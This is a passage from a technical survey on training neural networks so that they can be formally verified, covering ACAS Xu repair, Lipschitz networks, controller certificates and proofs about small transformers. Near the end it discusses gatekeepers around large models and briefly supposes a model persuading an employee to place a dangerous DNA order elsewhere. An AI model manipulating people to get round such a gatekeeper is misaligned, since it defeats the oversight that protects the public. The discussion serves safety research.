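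The comparison is probably unfair to the older method, the stability penalty. At a radius of 0.3, Liu and colleagues' version of the penalty gave proofs for 3.9% of the images on the small network. Xiao and colleagues had reported 80.68% in 2018 at the same radius, with what appears to be the same architecture and a weaker verifier. They had also made their network sparse. Its clean accuracy was 97.33%, compared with 99.2% for Liu and colleagues' version, which suggests that Liu and colleagues used a much lighter penalty. Combining the two methods raised the share of images with proofs to 79.0%, with a clean accuracy of 96.4%, which only roughly matched Xiao and colleagues' result.

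### Weights that share a sign

In *T4V*, Lin, Ivanov and colleagues try to avoid the cancelling effects that make interval bounds loose. In their example, two inputs, p and q, each lie between −0.01 and 0.01. One neuron computes p + q, another computes 3p + 3q, and the output is 5 times the first minus 3 times the second. The output equals −4(p + q), so it lies between −0.08 and 0.08, but interval bounds give −0.28 to 0.28.

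They prove that the error disappears in a chain of linear layers if all the weights within each layer have the same sign. With +3 instead of −3 in the example, the output is 14(p + q), and the interval from −0.28 to 0.28 is exact. But the interval is no narrower than before. It is exact because the true range has widened to match it, so exact intervals do not by themselves make a network robust.

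Strictly forbidding negative weights would limit the network too much, so Lin and colleagues penalize them. For each layer, they add 0.9 times the size of its negative weights to 0.1 times the size of its positive ones, then combine the total with the ordinary loss. After training, the negative weights were nearly zero. A classifier can still work with such weights because it compares scores. But the margin subtracts one score from another, and the theorem does not cover that subtraction.

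Three fully connected networks were trained on MNIST, and each was tested at its own radius, between 8/255 and 20/255. For the networks with two hidden layers, the share of images on which the verifier finished within a minute rose as high as 90%. The network with five hidden layers lost more accuracy. On CIFAR-10, at 3/255 and with two minutes per image, a small convolutional network also became much easier to verify. It lost some accuracy, and its results varied more between random seeds.

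### Networks that cannot change quickly

A stricter approach limits how fast the outputs can change anywhere. A network F is 1-Lipschitz if its output never moves farther than its input:

‖F(x′) − F(x)‖ ≤ ‖x′ − x‖ for all x and x′

Let distance be ordinary Euclidean distance, and let m be the margin between the two highest scores. If a perturbation of length δ lowers the top score by a and raises a rival by b, then a² + b² ≤ δ², so the margin shrinks by at most a + b ≤ √2·δ. The prediction therefore cannot change within

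certified radius = m/√2

If the top scores are 0.9 and 0.4, the radius is 0.5/√2, or about 0.35. This proof needs one run of the network and no search.

Such a network is usually a chain of 1-Lipschitz layers. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to build these layers using orthogonal matrices, which preserve all lengths. The first adds a penalty that pulls each weight matrix towards an orthogonal one, though the result may be only approximately orthogonal. The second uses a formula such as exp(θ − θᵀ), which gives an orthogonal matrix for any square matrix θ, so training can adjust θ freely. The third uses a training algorithm that moves only from one orthogonal matrix to another. Rotations are orthogonal, so the repeated 45-degree turns that inflated the interval boxes do not increase the Lipschitz bound.

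A Lipschitz constraint alone does not make a network robust. Dividing every score by a thousand makes the scores a thousand times less sensitive to changes in the input, but it also shrinks the margins by the same factor. Brau and colleagues warn that a 1-Lipschitz network trained without considering margins may be "certifiable but useless". Training therefore uses a loss such as max(0, √2·ε − m), which penalises any example whose margin m is too small for the target radius ε. *LiST* (2026) notes that a rigid constraint often keeps networks from producing the large margins they need.

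Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, report the following results for Euclidean perturbations.

| Dataset and network | Clean accuracy | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 256 million parameters | 85.0% | 73.2% | 43.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 512 million, with generated training images | 92.7% | 81.7% | 55.8% |
| TinyImageNet, 256 million | 45.5% | 35.0% | 18.0% |
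| ImageNet, 2 billion | 57.0% | 41.2% | – |

These radii are Euclidean distances, so they can't be compared directly with the per-pixel radii used so far. If all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image change by r, the Euclidean distance is about 55·r. A certificate at 36/255 therefore covers changes of up to only 0.65/255 per pixel, and one at 108/255 covers changes of up to about 1.95/255. So the larger CIFAR-10 network has at least 55.8% certified accuracy at nearly 2/255 per pixel. The best ReLU network in the previous section's comparison reached 66% at 2/255, but it was far smaller and its clean accuracy was 9 points lower.

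If each pixel changes by at most δ, each score of a 1-Lipschitz network changes by at most δ, so a prediction whose top score leads by m has a certified radius of m/2. Ordinary layers do badly on this measure, because keeping them 1-Lipschitz means the absolute weights into each neuron can add up to at most 1. Suppose an image has d black-or-white pixels and its class depends on whether all of them are white. When one pixel of an all-white image turns black, the average of the pixels falls by only 1/d, which gives a radius of 1/(2d), while the minimum falls from 1 to 0, which gives a radius of ½. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022) prove in *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* that on some datasets of this kind no network of ordinary 1-Lipschitz layers can achieve a radius above 1/(2d).

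Better designs build the maximum or minimum into the neuron. In *Towards Certifying L-infinity Robustness using Neural Networks with L-inf-dist Neurons* (2021), each neuron measures the largest difference between its inputs and a stored list of values. SortNet, by Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, generalises this by sorting the differences and then weighting them. De Palma calls it the best 1-Lipschitz design for per-pixel perturbations. Its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is higher than that of ReLU networks for perturbations of 8/255, but not 2/255.

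Rounding can break these certificates too. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, found counterexamples to certificates from a certifier that had been formally verified only for exact arithmetic. Murray also gives a method that adds a bound on the rounding error. The certificates also depend on an estimate of how much each layer can stretch its input. A common algorithm for this approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early makes the certified radius too large.

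### Lattice networks

A two-level lattice network computes a maximum of minimums,

f(x) = maxⱼ minᵢ ℓᵢ(x), with i ranging over group j

where each ℓᵢ is a linear function plus a constant. To prove that f never exceeds a limit c, a verifier only has to show, group by group, that no allowed input lifts every function in the group above c. That takes one linear program per group and no branching.

Lower limits are harder, because f falls below c only if every group contains a function below c, and there are many ways to choose one from each group. *Fast BATLLNN* (Ferlez, Khedr and Shoukry, 2021) presents a verifier built for upper and lower limits on each output. It finished the paper's own synthetic tests more than 400 times as fast as the nearest competitor. According to *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023), the verifier lists the regions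 into which flat boundaries divide the input space. This takes polynomial time when the number of inputs is fixed, so the method suits controllers with a few inputs better than image classifiers. The verifier could enter only one benchmark in 2023, and Ladner and colleagues still list that benchmark for 2026.

### What the methods give up

Stability and consistency training keep the ordinary ReLU architecture. If few neurons switch between active and inactive inside a box of inputs, a verifier has fewer cases to check, whichever output condition it is used to prove. However, developers lose some accuracy and still need a complete verifier, which may run out of time. Same-sign weights mainly help verifiers that rely on intervals, and they restrict what the network can compute.

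Lipschitz networks can be verified without a search, but the guarantee covers only one kind of change to the input, measured in one way. It does not directly prove other specifications, such as property 3 for ACAS Xu. The Lipschitz constraint also excludes standard attention, the central operation in transformers, because attention's output can change arbitrarily fast as its input changes. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

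The main objection to all these methods is that a network can be easy to analyse and still violate the property. If the specification is f(x) ≥ 0, a network that always outputs −0.1 has no unstable neurons and satisfies every Lipschitz constraint, but a verifier immediately shows that it violates the specification. Measurements of verification speed can hide this problem. Lin and colleagues count an image as verified whenever the verifier finishes, even if it finds a counterexample, so they measure robustness separately with an attack.

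Developers therefore combine these methods with a loss that trains the network to have the property itself. Xiao and colleagues always used adversarial training alongside the stability penalty. Liu and colleagues included the outputs in their consistency term and also tested it with adversarial training. Lin and colleagues added an IBP loss in a second set of experiments. Lipschitz networks need the margin loss, which uses the correct labels. Even then, a network can receive a certificate for a wrong prediction, because the certificate guarantees only that the prediction is stable.

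## Training and verifying in a loop against a written specification

A developer who needs one particular property, such as property 3 for ACAS Xu, can put a verifier inside the training process and keep training until the verifier accepts the network. Most methods of this kind follow the same loop:

1. Train the network on the data and on any extra loss terms collected so far.
2. Run the verifier. If it proves the specification, stop.
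3. Otherwise, take a counterexample, or a part of the input set that the verifier could not prove, and turn it into a loss term.
4. Return to step 1.

If the loop ends at step 2, the network comes with a proof, however it was trained. But the loop may never end. Suppose the network is f(x) = ReLU(x − t), where t is the only parameter and starts at 0. The specification is that f(x) ≤ 0 for every x from 0 to 10, which holds once t reaches 10. Suppose also that training always makes the smallest change that fixes the counterexamples found so far. If the verifier returns the worst counterexample, x = 10, training moves t to 10 and the second call succeeds. A verifier that stops at the first counterexample it finds might return 5, then 7.5, then 8.75, each time halfway between t and 10, and the loop would run forever. Overshooting each counterexample by 0.1 would end it in six rounds.

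*A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (2023) proves that the loop terminates for linear regression models, linear classifiers and single ReLU neurons when the specification is linear. As the example with t shows, such a guarantee depends on which counterexamples the verifier returns. For neural networks, the paper proves that the loop can run forever if the input set is unbounded. In its experiments, the loop still repaired networks when the verifier stopped early, and sometimes took less time, but why it terminates in those cases is an open problem.

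A computer can represent only finitely many inputs, so a loop that fixes every counterexample found so far must eventually stop, either with a proof or because no parameters fit them all. This guarantee is of little practical help, because the box around one MNIST digit holds about 10¹¹⁰⁹ images. A loss term for a whole region covers more inputs per round than one for a single point. *Trainify* applies this idea to reinforcement learning by training on a finite set of coarse abstract states and using counterexamples to refine them.

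### Training the ACAS Xu networks to be safe

Each of the 45 ACAS Xu networks has to satisfy some of the ten properties that Katz and colleagues wrote down, but 36 of the networks violate at least one. The violated properties include 2 and 8. Property 2 forbids a network from rating "clear of conflict" as the worst advisory when the intruder is distant and much slower. Property 8 allows only "clear of conflict" or a weak left turn in certain encounters.

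*ART* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) retrained these networks using input regions instead of counterexamples. ART computes a bound on the outputs for each region and measures how far the worst output inside that bound is from satisfying the specification. If this distance is zero for every region, the network provably meets the specification. Otherwise, ART adds the distances to the ordinary loss, takes a gradient step, and halves the regions with the largest distances.

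Their small worked example shows how splitting the input set tightens the bounds. A network receives an object's speed and angle, and must score "report" above "ignore" for objects ahead that are not moving away. Over the whole input set, interval bounds give a worst case in which "ignore" beats "report" by 11.875. Halving both input ranges gives four boxes with worst-case gaps between 3.125 and 9.125, so no real input can produce a gap of 11.875. Training on the full box would have spent effort on an error that cannot occur. The proof was complete after 11 iterations, with the input set split into 76 boxes.

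For ACAS Xu, ART used tighter bounds than intervals. The original training data are not public, so Lin and colleagues sampled inputs at random and labelled them with each original network's answers. "Accuracy" in the table therefore measures agreement with the original network.

| Networks | Training | Proved safe | Mean accuracy | Lowest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 with violations | ART | 36 | 96.10% | 90.38% |
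| 36 with violations | ART without cutting | 34 | 94.45% | 87.88% |
| 9 without violations | ART | 9 | 96.25% | 93.82% |
| 9 without violations | ART without cutting | 8 | 94.29% | 86.32% |

Training took a little over a minute per network. Most of the benefit came from the bound, since cutting the regions added only three safe networks and about two points of accuracy. The nine networks in the lower rows were already safe, so joining the stages could not make them safer, but ART still changed almost 4% of their answers.

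A loop that used only counterexamples did much worse. On eight representative networks, Lin and colleagues collected counterexamples from an external verifier, ReluVal, and trained on them alongside the original samples. They stopped after 20 passes because there was no further improvement. In most cases the loop failed to enforce the properties, and it sometimes reduced accuracy a lot. Today's verifiers are much stronger than ReluVal, so the loop might do better now, but a faster verifier would not stop training from correcting the network at one point and breaking it at another.

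ART does not always produce a network that satisfies every property. In a second task, the network had to predict whether two vehicles on curved paths would collide and satisfy 500 local robustness properties. The original network satisfied 328 of them with 99.87% accuracy. Training with ART raised the number to 481 but lowered accuracy to 96.83%, then got stuck in a local minimum.

In *Towards a study of performance for safe neural network training*, Kheterpal and Jeannin worry that gradient descent may need to pass through unsafe networks to reach good ones. They proposed three other ways to train ACAS Xu networks. The first penalizes distance from regions already verified as safe. The second lets the network be unsafe for a number of steps, called an "exploration budget", and restarts training from the last safe parameters if the network violates a property after the budget runs out. The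 third uses the verifier's intermediate results to adjust the last layer directly. Their experiments were still in progress, so they reported no accuracy figures.

### Repairing a network after training

Repair is the best argument for keeping training and verification separate. The developer trains the network for accuracy and then runs a verifier. If verification fails, the developer changes the parameters as little as possible; otherwise they stay the same.

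Repairing a network to meet a specification is probably harder in the worst case than verifying it. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) asks whether changing at most k parameters can make a network meet a specification. If the new values come from a finite grid, the problem is in the complexity class Σ₂ᵖ, which contains questions of the form "is there a change after which no input fails?" The paper conjectures that repair is as hard as anything in that class. It also notes that practical tools search over continuous weights and then round them. A proof obtained before rounding would need to be checked again afterwards.

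Early repair tools could handle only small pieces of a specification. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) fixed property 8 on one ACAS Xu network, but only on ten two-dimensional slices of its five-dimensional input set. The repaired network still classified all 5,466 comparison points correctly.

Tao and Thakur, in *Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks using Parametric Linear Relaxation*, removed the restriction to slices with a tool called PREPARED. A verifier's bounds treat weights as constants, but a repair tool has to treat them as unknowns. Suppose an input x lies between l and u and its weight w is unknown. The largest possible value of wx is the larger of wl and wu, and both are linear in w. A linear program can therefore enforce an upper limit v by requiring

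v ≥ wl and v ≥ wu

Lower limits work the same way. In later layers the ranges depend on unknown weights, so PREPARED freezes those layers' weights and changes only their constants. The linear program searches for the smallest edit whose bounds satisfy the specification. It can be solved in polynomial time, and any solution comes with a proof that the edited network meets the specification.

The edit can be larger than necessary, because the bounds are loose. Take the network with two cancelling neurons again, now with a constant that makes it unsafe:

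f(x) = a · ReLU(x) − c · ReLU(x) + b, with a = c = 1 and b = −0.1

The output is −0.1 everywhere, which violates f(x) ≥ 0. Raising b by 0.1 would fix it. But if PREPARED edits only the last layer, it bounds the two terms separately and requires b − c ≥ 0. If the size of an edit is the largest change to any one parameter, one smallest edit sets both b and c to 0.45. The output then rises from 0.45 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1. The linear program does not measure accuracy on data, and keeping the parameters close to their old values is only a rough substitute.

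Tao and Thakur tested PREPARED on networks and properties from the 2022 verification competition, using cases where the network violated the property. For comparison, they ran two older methods, each in a loop with a verifier. DL2 trains on a loss built from the property, and APRNN repairs the network's behavior on individual inputs.

| Task | Time limit | PREPARED | Loop with DL2 | Loop with APRNN |
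|---|---|---|---|---|
| One property per problem (423 problems) | 10 minutes | 423 | 185 | 117 |
| All properties at once (66 problems) | 1 hour | 62 | 45 | 48 |

PREPARED needed at most 45 seconds for a single property. *Provable Gradient Editing of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao and Thakur, 2025) later extended provable editing to constraints on a network's gradients. These constraints can encode safety rules or physical laws.

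These results weaken the case for putting a verifier in the loop from the first training step. They give less support for ignoring provability, because PREPARED also chooses parameters to suit a bound, though it does so at the end, in one optimisation.

#### Correcting the output instead

*Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* (Leino, Fromherz and colleagues, 2021) adds a layer after the network's output and leaves the parameters unchanged. For each input, the layer checks which preconditions hold and whether the order of the scores satisfies the matching postconditions. If not, it reorders the scores, keeping the network's first choice whenever the specification allows it. For property 3, if "clear of conflict" comes first and "weak left" second, the layer could swap them. The combined system satisfies the specification by construction, so nobody has to verify the network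 inside it.

All 45 corrected ACAS Xu networks were safe and agreed with the originals on every test point, while Leino and colleagues measured about 94% agreement for ART. ART therefore changed about 6% of the answers on those points, although safety did not require it. The corrected network for the vehicle-collision task satisfied all 500 properties with no loss of accuracy. The layer added about a quarter of a millisecond per ACAS Xu input.

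If a network violates its specification after its parameters are fixed, no verifier can prove that the network meets it. Adding a correction layer can make the whole system meet the specification without changing those parameters. This works only if a program can check the precondition while the system runs and the postcondition concerns the order of the scores. Nine of the ten ACAS Xu properties meet both conditions. Local robustness around a new photograph does not, because the layer would have to identify which original image an altered one came from.

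Another option is a Safety Net, which combines a network, to save memory, with part of the original lookup table, to guarantee correct answers. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) varies the network's architecture to make the whole system as small as possible while meeting the requirements of EASA, the European aviation safety agency.

### Turning a formula into a loss

ART measures a distance to the specification. Differentiable logics generalise this by translating any formula of a suitable kind into a loss. DL2, one of the best known, gives a true formula the value 0 and a false one a positive number, using three main rules:

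- a ≤ b becomes max(0, a − b).
- "A and B" becomes the sum of their two values, which is zero only if both are.
- "A or B" becomes the product, which is zero if either is.

The lowest score wins in ACAS Xu, so property 3 requires at least one of the other four advisories to score below "clear of conflict". Write y₀ for the score of "clear of conflict" and y₁ to y₄ for the others. Ignoring ties, the postcondition becomes

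max(0, y₁ − y₀) · max(0, y₂ − y₀) · max(0, y₃ − y₀) · max(0, y₄ − y₀)

If y₀ is 1 and the others are 1.5, 2, 3 and 4, the loss is 0.5 × 1 × 2 × 3 = 3. A small decrease in y₁ reduces the loss six times as much as the same decrease in y₄, so training most strongly lowers the score closest to y₀. ART uses the smallest of the four gaps instead of their product, so of the four advisories, only the closest receives a gradient.

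A loss of zero at one input proves the postcondition only for that input. The specification covers a whole set of inputs, so training needs the largest loss over that set, which it usually estimates with an attack. Suppose x ranges from 0 to 1 and a network outputs 1 everywhere except between 0.500 and 0.501, where the output dips in a V shape to −1. For the specification f(x) ≥ 0, the loss is zero everywhere outside the middle half of the dip, so an attack that starts outside that region has no slope to follow. An attack with 30 random starts would find the error only about 1.5% of the time. If training instead computes a sound upper bound on the loss over the whole set, as in ART, a bound of zero proves that the network meets the specification.

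### Stating the property once

Developers often write the same property separately for training and for verification, and the two versions can end up different. Small errors are easy to find even in published papers. Property 2 limits the intruder's speed to at most 60 feet per second, but Flinkow and colleagues list 60 among the lower limits when they translate the property into a box of inputs. The introduction to ART says that what seems to be the same property requires the network to choose "clear of conflict", which is stricter than requiring only that this option not rank last.

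*Vehicle*, by Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, presents a language in which the developer writes the property once. A compiler translates the property into a training loss (using DL2 or one of several other logics), queries for the verifier Marabou, and code for Agda, a proof assistant in which people can reason about the rest of the system.

Their example is a car that has to stay on a straight road in a crosswind. A proof in Agda shows that it will, as long as the wind and the sensor error stay within stated limits and the controller satisfies one condition. If p is the current position reading in metres, q the previous one and u the controller's output, then

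if |p| ≤ 3.25 and |q| ≤ 3.25, then |u + 2p − q| < 1.25

The network doesn't receive metres, though. The program first rescales positions from between −4 and 4 to between 0 and 1. In the network's own units, x₀ and x₁, the condition forbids

16x₀ − 8x₁ + u ≤ 2.75 and 16x₀ − 8x₁ + u ≥ 5.25

whenever both inputs lie between 0.09375 and 0.90625. Few people would recognise this as a statement about a road. Vehicle does the conversion, so an engineer can check the version in metres.

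Daggitt and colleagues also proved in Agda that, in a general sense, the loss and the verifier queries express the same property, but training on that loss does not guarantee that the network satisfies the property. Vehicle stores a hash, a short fingerprint of the network file, to keep an old proof from being applied to a new network. If somebody retrains the network, the hash no longer matches and the Agda proof fails.

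CAISAR, another platform with its own specification language, can pass one specification to many verifiers but doesn't compile it for training. Vehicle does, though Cordeiro and colleagues point out that Vehicle connects to far fewer tools.

#### What property-driven training achieves

Flinkow and colleagues tested training with differentiable logics on MNIST and on a small controller for a gliding drone. On MNIST, the property limited the change in each output to 0.05 when every pixel changed by up to 0.3. Under attack, the ordinary network satisfied it for 0.49% of test images, and the network trained with DL2, one of these logics, satisfied it for 92.38%. Accuracy on unaltered images fell from 99.30% to 96.96%. A network trained with fuzzy logic, which gives formulas degrees of truth between 0 and 1, did about as well under attack, but its accuracy on unaltered images fell to 86.27%.

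The drone's controller reads six measurements and shifts the centre of mass to keep the drone on a sloping line. The next table shows how often each network satisfied four properties under attack. The error columns give the typical prediction error as a share of the output's range, calculated from the published figures.

| Property | Ordinary: satisfied | DL2: satisfied | Ordinary: error | DL2: error |
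|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch down when far above the line | 34% | 98% | 3% | 6% |
| Moderate output when close and well angled | 0% | 95% | 3% | 9% |
| Pitch up when diving fast towards the line | 0% | 95% | 3% | 10% |
| Output changes slowly near the line | 0% | 72% | 3% | 15% |

The published drone percentages are all multiples of 1/64, so each probably comes from only 64 test cases. More importantly, all these results come from attacks, which can miss violations, so the true rates may be lower, and nothing has been proved about any of the networks. Even so, the ordinary controller failed three of the four properties in every attacked case, although it was accurate on average. Flinkow and colleagues suggest adding ideas from certified training to their loss, which would bring it closer to ART.

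### Learning a controller and its certificate together

A property of one network output is often not what an engineer cares about. A controller acts again and again, and the engineer wants to know where the system ends up. A Lyapunov function can answer that. Let s be the state of the system, with the target at 0, and let s⁺ be the next state once the controller has acted. A function V certifies the controller on a region if

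- V(0) = 0,
- V(s) > 0 for every other s in the region, and
- V(s⁺) ≤ 0.9 · V(s) for every s in the region.

Any fixed factor below 1 would work in place of 0.9. The next step is to choose a level c such that every state with V(s) ≤ c lies inside the region, and so does the state that follows it. If the system starts in one of these states, V never rises above c and shrinks towards zero, so the system approaches the target. The states with V(s) ≤ c form the verified region.

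Training can adjust the controller and V at the same time. Cut the region into boxes, and for each box B compute an upper bound U_B on V(s⁺) − 0.9 · V(s). A joint loss is then

Σ over boxes B of max(0, U_B)

This loss alone has a useless solution, V = 0 everywhere. A common remedy is to build the second condition into the formula for V, for example by adding a small multiple of |s|. Training must also favor a large verified region, or it could succeed by shrinking the region.

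A system with one number as its state shows why the boxes have to be small. Let s⁺ = 1.2s + u, so that the state grows when u = 0, and let u = −k·s and V(s) = |s|. The best choice is k = 1.2, which reaches the target in one step. But on the box from 0.5 to 1, interval arithmetic bounds 1.2s and −1.2s separately, so it allows s⁺ to be anywhere from −0.6 to 0.6. The bound on V(s⁺) is then 0.6, while 0.9 · V(s) may be as low as 0.45, so the proof fails. No other k gives a better bound, so training alone can't fix this. Splitting the box at 0.75 lowers the bound to 0.3 in each half, and the proof succeeds in both.

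During training, certified training with branch and bound (CT-BaB) lowers certified bounds on the violation and splits the boxes where the bounds stay too high, much as ART does for a single network. Splitting is not enough near the target, though. For a box from 0 to r, interval bounds allow |s⁺| to reach 1.2r while V(s) may be 0, so the proof fails however small r is. A method needs tighter bounds or a separate argument there.

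Scale has been a problem for learned certificates. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) reports that related work with guarantees for unlimited time had not gone beyond 30 neurons in comparable settings. Changes in the environment, such as a new obstacle, can also invalidate a certificate after deployment. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) proposes repairing the certificate only in a box around the obstacle, instead of retraining everything or overriding unsafe actions as they occur.

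### Starting from a controller that is already safe

Teuber and colleagues' method, VerSAILLE, starts from a control envelope instead of learning a certificate. The envelope is a rule that defines which actions are safe in each state without choosing between them. The method relies on an existing proof, written in a logic for physical systems, that any controller that stays within the envelope is safe forever. VerSAILLE derives a specification for the network from that proof, and a verifier checks the finished network against it.

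A simplified version of their cruise-control example shows what such a specification looks like. A car follows another at a gap of p metres and closes in at v metres per second. It can brake at up to B metres per second squared, and its controller acts every T seconds. It can still avoid a crash if p > v²/(2B). While the car is closing in, the envelope therefore allows an acceleration a only if the same will be true T seconds later:

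p − vT − aT²/2 > (v + aT)²/(2B)

Take B = 5, T = 1, v = 10 and p = 25. With a = 0, the left side is 15 and the right side is 10, so the action is safe. With a = 2, the left side is 14 and the right side is 14.4, so the action is unsafe. If a network satisfies the condition in every state with p > v²/(2B), each step leaves the car in another such state. The verifier therefore only has to consider one step to give a guarantee with no time limit.

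Standard verifiers accept only linear constraints, so they could not handle the squared terms directly. Teuber and colleagues added a procedure called Mosaic that encloses the curves between straight lines, runs an ordinary verifier on the pieces, and checks any counterexamples exactly. Ladner and colleagues report that the new version of the VNN-LIB query language can at least express nonlinear operations.

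They applied the method to eight networks for vertical collision avoidance, related to ACAS Xu, each with 270 ReLUs. With intruders in level flight and "clear of conflict" advisories excluded, two networks were proved safe in about 20 minutes each. The other six were unsafe, and Mosaic took between 3.7 and 5.5 hours per network to list every region of counterexamples. The number of regions per network ranged from about 5,300 to 49,000. In one case, a network issued a climb advisory and then reversed it, which led to a near collision six seconds later. When the intruder could climb or descend, even the two safe networks had counterexamples.

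They also trained a controller to steer an airship in wind. The controller performed very well on average, but verification showed that unlikely gusts made it unsafe in large parts of its input space.

VerSAILLE can prove that a finished controller is safe for all time, but it can't repair an unsafe one. The counterexample regions could guide retraining, which would turn the method into another loop of training and verifying. Teuber and colleagues say that a shortage of neural controllers that are safe for all time limits further case studies.

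## Large models: explanations built during training, and proofs of individual outputs

Most of the networks in the previous sections are small, and their specifications fit on a few lines. Large language models are much bigger and can't be specified so briefly. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, over a thousand times as many as the largest classifier in the 2026 verification competition, and newer models can have trillions. Some researchers are looking for arguments about such models that are shorter or less strict than proofs. Others train the model to prove that its individual outputs are correct, without proving anything about the model itself.

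### Obstacles at scale

There are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 50,000. A verifier bounds the outputs for many inputs at once instead of checking each one, but its bounds loosen with each layer, and large models have many layers. They also rely on attention, whose output can change arbitrarily fast as its input changes.

Rounding is also a bigger problem in large models than in small networks. They run in low-precision number formats to save memory and time, and they split each sum across many processors. The order of the additions can depend on what else the machine is doing, and a different order can change the rounding, so the same prompt can give slightly different scores on different runs.

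Even a perfect verifier would need a specification, such as Property 3 for ACAS Xu, which rules out one advisory in one kind of encounter. Nobody has a similar formula for "never deceives the user", because whether a paragraph deceives someone depends on what it means and what the reader already believes. A developer could train a second network to recognise deception and use it in the postcondition, but the proof would only rule out what that network recognises as deception.

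Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) adds that a proof is always about a mathematical model, so a guarantee about the physical world also depends on how well the model fits the world and how precisely the starting conditions are measured. Dickson doubts that either will be good enough for the threats people worry about most, which involve human bodies and whole societies. Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic is also sceptical that formal verification can guarantee the safety of large models.

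Steve Omohundro, who has argued alongside Max Tegmark for provably safe AI, agrees that proofs about the weights of a transformer are impractical, but proposes placing gatekeepers around the model that check proofs of its actions. A gatekeeper is a program or device that stands between the model and something dangerous, such as a DNA synthesiser, and lets an action through only if it comes with a proof that it follows stated rules. This is proof-carrying code with an AI system as the untrusted programmer. The correction layer that Leino and colleagues put behind the ACAS Xu networks is a simple gatekeeper, since it enforces the specification whatever the network outputs.

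Gatekeepers avoid the problem of size, because nobody has to analyse the model. They also make rounding manageable, because a gatekeeper can be an ordinary program that uses exact arithmetic. They don't supply the missing specification, though. A gatekeeper can compare each DNA order with a list of known pathogens, but nobody can write a rule that covers every sequence that would harm a person. A gatekeeper also checks only what passes through it, so it can't block an order that the model persuades an employee to place with another company.

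### Proving the accuracy of a small transformer

Someone who understands how a network works might be able to prove things about it with much less computation. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this on 151 transformers, trained in the ordinary way from different random seeds to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each transformer has one attention layer and no ReLU neurons. Their average accuracy was 99.92% over all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) inputs.

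The specification here is a lower bound b on accuracy, the share of all inputs on which the model gives the right answer. The proof consists of a program that computes b from the weights and a theorem that, for any weights, the program's result never exceeds the true accuracy. Gross and colleagues prove the theorem once for each strategy, so the length of the proof for a given model is roughly the amount of computation needed to run the program.

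The longest proof runs the model on every input. Shorter ones rely on how the model works. The attention layer gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number one below it, so the largest number dominates, and the model then copies it to the output. Attention takes weighted averages, so a model that answers correctly on certain simple sequences, each with at most three distinct numbers, must also answer correctly on mixtures of them. The "cubic" proof therefore checks only the simple sequences. Still shorter proofs look at pairs of numbers, bound the parts of the model separately, and assume the parts combine in the worst way.

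| Proof | Operations, roughly | Accuracy proved, mean |
|---|---|---|
| Every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.31% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging trick | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| Sub-cubic, with a crude approximation of one part | 2²¹ | 0.0003% |

The cubic proof cuts the work about four-million-fold and gives up less than 5 percentage points. The next sixteenfold cut costs another 25 points.

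The averaging trick addresses the same problem as in the network with two cancelling neurons, where separate bounds miss the cancellation. It moves the average of one part of the model into the other before bounding either. Using it well requires knowing that both parts depend on the same variable, and in these models, using that knowledge doubled the accuracy the proof could guarantee.

The results also support the argument that ordinary training does not select for provability. Across seeds, the standard deviation was only 0.15 points for true accuracy but 3.3 points for the accuracy proved by the sub-cubic method. Part of the variation in proved accuracy came from the table of attention scores, which is nearly "rank one", meaning here that a single pattern, larger numbers getting more attention, accounts for almost all of it. Models with tables closer to rank one tended to have tighter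 bounds. Penalizing departures from this pattern during training might therefore make the proofs tighter, although Gross and colleagues worked only with finished weights.

Gross and colleagues consider the most serious obstacle to be what they call compounding structureless errors. The main pattern in the attention scores is about 620 times as strong as the next one, so ignoring everything else causes little error. But the table of scores is a product of four matrices. To save work, one could approximate each matrix separately and assume that the four small errors reinforce each other as much as possible. The resulting error bound is orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the accuracy bound becomes worthless. In the trained model the errors mostly don't reinforce each other, and Gross and colleagues suspect that often there is no short explanation for this. If they are right,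 understanding a large model better would not be enough to make a proof short.

### Training the explanation

*Compact Proofs* needed people to study the model and write a proof strategy by hand. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) applied the same approach to networks that learn the multiplication table of a finite group. Its verifier uses an interpretation of the network to build an idealised copy, whose margins are easy to bound, and then bounds how far the real network's scores can be from the copy's. An input counts as proved if the copy's margin is larger than that bound. In one example, the verifier proved 100% accuracy using the new interpretation and 0% using an older one. The method gave useful bounds for most of the trained networks, but it also depended on people working out what the networks were doing.

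*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) tries to automate this step. A crosscoder is a second network that reconstructs a model's internal values at many layers from one shared list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The proof follows the features from layer to layer. If ε is the largest error so far, and the next layer can stretch differences by a factor K, then after that layer the error is at most

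K · ε + (the new error in that layer)

With K = 2 and a new error of 0.1 in each layer, the bound after ten layers is 102.3, so small errors in each layer can still produce a large bound.

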